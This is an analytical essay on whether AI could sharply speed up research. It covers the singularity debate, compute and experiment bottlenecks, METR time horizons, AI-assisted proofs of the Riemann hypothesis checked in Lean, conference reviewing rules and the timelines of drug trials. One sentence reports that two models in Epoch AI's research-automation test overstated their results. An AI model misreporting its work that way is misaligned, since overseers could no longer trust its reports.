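The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is much more sceptical. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he argues that explosive growth is an extraordinary thing to claim and that its supporters have not produced the evidence needed. He cites a 1960 model that fitted the growth of the world's population and implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Population growth slowed instead. Ideas also get harder to find, and Thorstad says this difficulty lies in the problems themselves, so replacing human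 researchers with machines can't remove it.

The fishing-out effect is real, but the research equation already includes it. The effect slows progress only if AI labour grows too slowly to offset it, and Thorstad doesn't show that this would happen.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If a process has ten equally long parts and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the whole process goes only ten times as fast. But Chan and colleagues think governments should prepare for a tenfold speed-up. Thorstad mainly disputes the idea that AI will become many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Someone could agree with him and still expect a decade's progress in a year.

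Thorstad also observes that exponentially more computing power has produced only linear gains in chess, Go and weather forecasting. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens this argument. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which an extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Linear gains in rating are therefore exponential gains in the odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, so we can't conclude from chess that returns are diminishing in the sense that matters for AI research.

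In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps improve AI but estimates that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He thinks impressive scores mask sharply diminishing returns, and he sees no sign of runaway acceleration. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

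Chan and colleagues agree that the feedback is not yet strong enough, but they think newer systems are probably getting close. Whether a fivefold to tenfold gap is reassuring depends on how fast it is closing, if at all. If the feedback doubled in strength every year, the gap would close in about 2.3 to 3.3 years. Naam's estimate is therefore a better argument against an explosion now than against one in 2029.

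Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast. But AI may not advance as quickly in AI research as it has in mathematics, because testing a new training method may take weeks of experiments, while a proof assistant can check a proof in minutes.

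Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is a high estimate for about two years ahead from someone on the sceptical side, who has long stressed that progress takes compute and data as well as clever researchers. His median date for full automation was 2040.

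### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Computing power may be as scarce at AI companies as microscopes were in the laboratory with ten researchers, because AI researchers have to train models to test their ideas.

Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 useful experiments a month, and its researchers find an algorithm that halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If experiments only need to reach the same performance as before, the company can now run 200 a month. But it will probably also use the algorithm to train a more advanced model. If experiments have to grow in proportion to that model to remain informative, each one will take as many chips as before, and the company can still run only 100 a month, even if it had millions of extra AI researchers.

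In an analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu conclude that software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in this way. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can often predict how a large model will perform from a series of very small ones, but they have also drawn wrong conclusions from small experiments, as OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size showed.

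Better researchers might also need fewer experiments, because they could choose more informative ones or learn more from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for a separate coding agent to run and interpreted the results. On each task, Jaffe and Sherburn compared the model with the best attempt by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

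This is among the best evidence that individual intelligence can partly make up for a shortage of equipment. If a company used its experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently, the effect would be the same as having 2.3 times as many chips for that kind of research. The gain might be much smaller at a leading company, whose own researchers may choose experiments better than the recruited experts did. The tasks were also defined in advance, and deciding what to work on is a large part of research.

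Epoch AI tested something closer to a major discovery in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It gave two models thousands of dollars to spend on experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

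A shortage of compute doesn't explain this failure very well, since people had shown that a much better method existed. The models seem to have lacked good ideas, or the judgement to recognise them. So compute may limit a company whose AI researchers have more good ideas than they can test, but the quality of ideas still limits today's models on at least some problems. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI researchers. These reports would help show which of the three is scarce.

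### What AI systems can do in research now

METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Time horizons have been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach a month of full-time work in the autumn of 2027.

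A model that fails half the time still needs someone to notice the failures, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean it can replace a researcher for 27 hours. Ord adds that a time horizon behaves like the average time between breakdowns of a machine. It could become infinite if a model stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, even if the model lacked creativity or couldn't learn on the job. The horizon is a good measure of how quickly models are improving at well-defined work, but not of how close they are to doing all of AI research.

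Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from about 1 per cent in March (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, September 2026). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might judge another Claude's work generously.

Claude's 26 per cent share of the research probably increases its speed by much less than readers might expect. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90 per cent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. The calculation leaves out Claude's help with the other 74 per cent, and any research that people would never have had time to do. But it explains how AI could do a quarter of a company's research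 without an obvious explosion in speed, and why the last few per cent matter so much.

### Old expectations and recent events

Hanson's 2019 forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away now looks wrong. AI systems can complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They still lack some human abilities, but very few people now expect them to take a century to acquire the rest. Hanson's other claim, that no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world, has held up much better so far, since several leading companies remain close together.

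Chollet expected self-improving systems to make linear progress. Time horizons grew from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months, which is not linear, though Chollet could reply that this growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as with chess ratings. But growth has sped up even on that scale. Chan and colleagues note that time horizons used to double about every seven months, roughly twice the doubling time METR now reports. The acceleration doesn't prove that AI is speeding up its own development, because companies also spent far more on chips over the same period.

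In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, checked 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated AI, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

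Todd was more optimistic about AI than most, but his forecast was too low as well. He predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September. These underestimates are a good reason to distrust forecasts that put major advances decades away. They are a weaker reason to expect a software explosion, because the forecasts Todd scored were mostly about how far AI would get with more money, chips and people each year, and a software explosion would have to continue without those increases.

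## Where institutions limit what AI can speed up, and where they do not

A computer can check a finished proof overnight, but a company with a new heart drug has to wait years to see whether it reduces heart attacks. Mathematicians and drug researchers can use the same AI models, so comparing the two fields is a good way to find out how much of the delay in research comes from a shortage of intelligence.

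Three rates are easy to confuse: how fast AI capability improves, how fast people and machines add tested knowledge that others can use (the rate of discovery), and how fast people and organizations put AI and its discoveries to use. METR's time horizons, for example, measure only AI capability.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis in a day

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. Nobody proved it for 167 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

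Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, but no paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a referee 17 years to read at 40 pages a day. Volunteers checked the code in about a day, following four steps set out in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

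1. They confirmed that the formal statement was right. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, went through the whole proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

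On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, covering a more general version of the hypothesis. According to Torres, another mathematician had already spent months on the draft. Within about eight hours of the posting, readers had told Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find.

Other results came quickly too. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, a November 2026 article in The Quantum Insider, describes a research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, that found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The result means that on most inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs.

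On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs that VP and VNP differ. That looks like a multiple discovery, although one company may have hurried its release because of the other. Either way, if one company had not found a proof, the result would probably have been delayed very little.

### What mathematicians had already built

Claude and Alpöge relied on a lot of earlier work. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and Amazon later supported its development, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026). Volunteers have built Mathlib up to more than a million lines since 2017. Anthropic supplied the model and the computing power.

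Without Lean, Alpöge might have had a correct proof that nobody could trust for years. AI could probably write a new proof checker, and Huxiu reports that Claude wrote one of the checkers the volunteers used. But a checker from the same source as the proof isn't very reassuring on its own. It helped that other people had written their own checkers, and that experts had agreed on the statement before anyone had a proof to defend.

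Lean also checks only the formal proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down. The solution came with a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that the two proofs do not correspond, so a successful check of one is little evidence that the other is correct.

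The literature and the proof checker were probably necessary for these results but not the bottleneck in 2026, because both had existed for years without anyone proving the Riemann hypothesis. The biggest recent change was in the models, so these results are some of the best evidence that more intelligence can speed up discovery when the other inputs are already in place. They are weaker evidence that machines can do this alone, since Alpöge guided Claude for months. But most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

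### Where the delay went

People now have correct proofs that they don't understand. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao ranked the Riemann proof as the least "digested" of three new AI-assisted results. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires formal publication and at least two years of public scrutiny before it awards its $1 million prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

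Understanding matters because mathematicians often want a new method more than an answer. In September, Tao (2026) used Navier–Stokes as an example. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so a solution would hardly change weather forecasting. Its main value would be what people learned by finding it, and Tao worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. If he is right, AI could speed up discovery this year and slow it down later, though an AI that can find a proof may also learn to explain it.

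Conferences have a more immediate problem, which is a rapid rise in submissions. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. Even with the new rules in effect, STOC's public list has 1,665 papers. The organizers say that AI lets people make progress on important problems without understanding them, so some authors might be unable to answer basic questions about their own work.

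Under the new rules, each author can submit at most five papers, and every author must be human. Papers appear publicly under their authors' names as soon as the conference receives them. Authors and reviewers can use AI if they disclose it. An author must also appear in a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

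STOC's committee has 99 members. If three members read each paper, each member would read about 50 papers this time, compared with 24 before, though outside reviewers take on some of the work. Papers are due on 2 November and decisions will be announced on 1 February, so the committee will take three months to choose which results deserve a talk. By comparison, volunteers took a day to establish that one enormous proof was correct.

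The submission counts don't show how many of the extra papers came from AI, because some fields were already growing fast. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, went from 12,000 to 20,000 and then 60,000. The counts also don't show that discovery has slowed, because authors can post a paper online without waiting for a committee. There are now too few people who can judge which papers are worth reading, and better AI reviewers might relieve that shortage.

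Academic institutions can also adapt faster than their reputation suggests. STOC's committee changed its rules in time for the next conference. In *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announced that FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability, would allow AI-written text if authors disclose it. The conference had prohibited such text a year earlier.

### Why a drug takes years

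Before doctors can prescribe a new drug, a company has to test it on people. The usual steps in the United States are:

| Step | What happens | What mostly sets the time |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The company files a plan and waits 30 days, while ethics boards and hospitals approve their parts | Rules and paperwork |
| Phase 1 | A few dozen people take the drug to test its safety | Biology, and rules about raising the dose slowly |
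| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients take it to see whether it seems to work | Finding patients, and biology |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds or thousands of patients take it or a comparison treatment | Finding patients, and how often the disease strikes |
| Review | Regulators study the results, usually for 6 to 12 months | Rules and staff |

Phase 3 is often the longest step, and biology and rules are hard to separate there. Consider a trial that counts deaths and gives the drug to half the patients. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of evidence, it needs roughly this many deaths in total:

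deaths needed ≈ 42 ÷ (ln *h*)²

Here *h* is the death rate with the drug divided by the rate without it. If the drug cuts the death rate by a quarter, *h* is 0.75 and the trial needs about 508 deaths. If it halves the rate, the trial needs about 88. With 100 deaths a year among the patients, the weaker drug takes about five years to test and the stronger one takes less than a year.

In a clinical trial, the disease determines how often patients die, while money, hospitals and regulations determine how many patients join. Institutions also set the standard of evidence the trial must meet. Intelligence can help by producing a better drug or identifying the patients most likely to benefit from it.

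Some waits are much harder to shorten. If a drug is meant to prevent dementia in people who are now sixty, researchers have to wait many years to see whether it does. Regulators could accept an earlier sign, such as a change in a blood protein, but first someone has to show that the change predicts fewer cases of dementia.

Covid-19 vaccines show how much institutions can change development time. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, then took eleven more months to test it and get emergency authorization. That was still extremely fast, because governments paid for manufacturing before the results were in and companies overlapped steps they usually take one at a time. The virus was also so common that the trials quickly recorded enough infections.

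### Teslo's case against intelligence as the bottleneck

In *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, Teslo (2026) argues that regulation and trials will limit medicine more than ever in the age of AI. Trials take about seven years and cost more than $1 billion per drug. Suppose a drug also takes four years to find and one to review. If AI made finding it instantaneous, the drug would reach patients after eight years instead of twelve.

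Teslo's main evidence is "Eroom's law" (Moore's law spelled backwards), the decades-long fall in the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research, even as scientific tools got far better. But this doesn't show that regulation caused the decline. Drug research may suffer from the fishing-out effect, like research on chips and crops, and a new drug often has to beat good, cheap ones that already exist.

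In a more direct case, scientists saved an infant known as "baby KJ" with a gene-editing therapy made for one patient. They know how to do the same for other children, but manufacturing the therapies costs too much, partly because of regulation.

Teslo also treats China as a natural experiment in faster trials. Chinese companies now account for more than half of large Western drug companies' licensing deals, up from none a decade ago. But China also gained scientists and investment over those years, so the trial rules can't be the only cause of the increase.

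Around nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better predictions let companies raise the success rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the same number of trials would produce twice as many useful drugs, without any change in the rules. Teslo is therefore right that faster laboratory work can't shorten a trial, but goes too far in saying that it won't help.

Teslo's own chart supports this. According to the chart, the decline in research productivity seems to have eased over the past decade, partly because genetics made it easier to predict which drugs would work, and partly because companies put more effort into cancer and rare diseases, where approval is often easier. The first reason is a gain in knowledge, while the second depends on the rules. The two also reinforce each other, because trials produce the human data that researchers need to train better models.

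### A century in a decade, or decades of diffusion

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". Economists ask how much more a farm would produce with one more worker, which depends on how much land it has. Amodei asks how much a task would gain from extra intelligence, given its other limits, such as slow experiments, missing data and laws. He expects these limits to constrain AI heavily at first, and AI to find ways around many of them over time. He forecast that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

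Amodei argues that much of the time in clinical trials goes to measuring the effects of drugs that barely work. The calculation above supports him, but it doesn't show that AI will find many drugs that halve a death rate. Even in a faster trial, researchers would still have to find patients and wait for long-term side effects.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse forecast that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI's labour is comparable in size to that of humans, the total will therefore start to grow much faster.

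They expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. But this unevenness makes their tenfold average hard to reach. If half of all fields went only 1.5 times as fast, the other half would have to go 18.5 times as fast. Fields also depend on one another, so a lack of results from a slower field may eventually hold back a faster one.

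MacAskill and Moorhouse see slow institutions as a danger as well as a limit. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, which would cut the Cuban Missile Crisis to 31 hours. For decision-makers, this would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building products with them, and getting people to adopt those products, and they think each has its own speed limit. Cotra and Narayanan discuss self-driving cars as an example in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers have to test the cars in real traffic to find their failures, which takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

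These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because MacAskill and Moorhouse write mainly about discovery and Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about use. A chemist could design a better battery in a week, and it could still take twenty years to reach most cars. The two pairs of writers do disagree about whether a burst of discovery would soon transform industry. The mathematical results of 2026 can't settle that, because proving a theorem doesn't involve manufacturing anything.

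### Whether AI could redesign the institutions

People often reply that a sufficiently intelligent AI would change the rules too. At a dinner, Teslo compared medicine to housing. People have known how to build better homes for decades, but homes cost more than ever because building them depends on political will. An employee of an AI company replied that AI would soon be "hyperpersuasive" and that it already beat professional debaters on some tests.

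The reply is convincing when the delay consists of work AI can do. AI systems can draft applications, compare hospital contracts and search medical records for suitable patients. They could also help regulators read the results faster.

It is less convincing when the delay comes from the standard of evidence. Researchers might eventually replace part of a trial with a computer simulation of the body. But a regulator needs good reason to believe the simulation, and the obvious way to provide that is to compare its predictions with the results of real trials. AI could make this much quicker in the long run, but someone has to run those trials first.

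The reply is weakest when everyone already knows what to change. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. The agency had to give the public at least 15 days' notice, which could explain about half the wait. People could see this without superintelligence, but someone with authority had to decide that saving two weeks was worth giving the public less warning.

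So far, the evidence shows people redesigning institutions, sometimes quickly and sometimes with AI's help. Claude wrote a proof checker, but the Lean community decided to rely on it alongside others. STOC's committee rewrote its rules because of AI, after its members debated at length. An AI that scores well in debates may still be unable to change a law, because officials also answer to voters, companies and injured patients. *AI as Social Technology* similarly denies that human-level AI would bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

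In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that AI could transform society but that human and organizational change will set the pace. They object to people who point out that clinical trials are slow but don't ask how to make drug testing faster, for example by removing barriers to computer simulation or rethinking how regulators work. Their new research organization will study such questions but has few answers yet.

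### What scientists and businesses report

For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. In a 50-hour week, that is like working about 1.16 times as fast.

About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Backlogs should grow if AI speeds up thinking more than laboratory work, just as the ten researchers with one microscope would build up a queue. But a longer list may just contain more weak ideas. The scientists also reported spending a lot of time checking AI's output and leaning towards safer questions, which could slow discovery in ways that hours saved don't measure.

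The figures are self-reported, and Google, which led the study, sells AI. OpenAI has a similar interest in Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), a study of 1,819 scientists on one of its research plans. Reading and writing made up more than half of their scientific messages, and 98 per cent of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Scientists who sign up for such a plan are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most. Neither study measures discoveries, so AI's effect on most sciences is still unknown.

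AI use outside science is broad but often light. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In computing and publishing, the share is above 60 per cent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent.

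These numbers fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than they fit a sudden transformation. But each firm counts once, whether one employee drafts emails with AI or a thousand agents write its software. Growth in spending looks less gradual, since the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has risen faster than superforecasters expected. AI companies can also use their own models in research as soon as the models work, so slow adoption elsewhere would hold back AI research mainly by leaving those companies with less money for chips.
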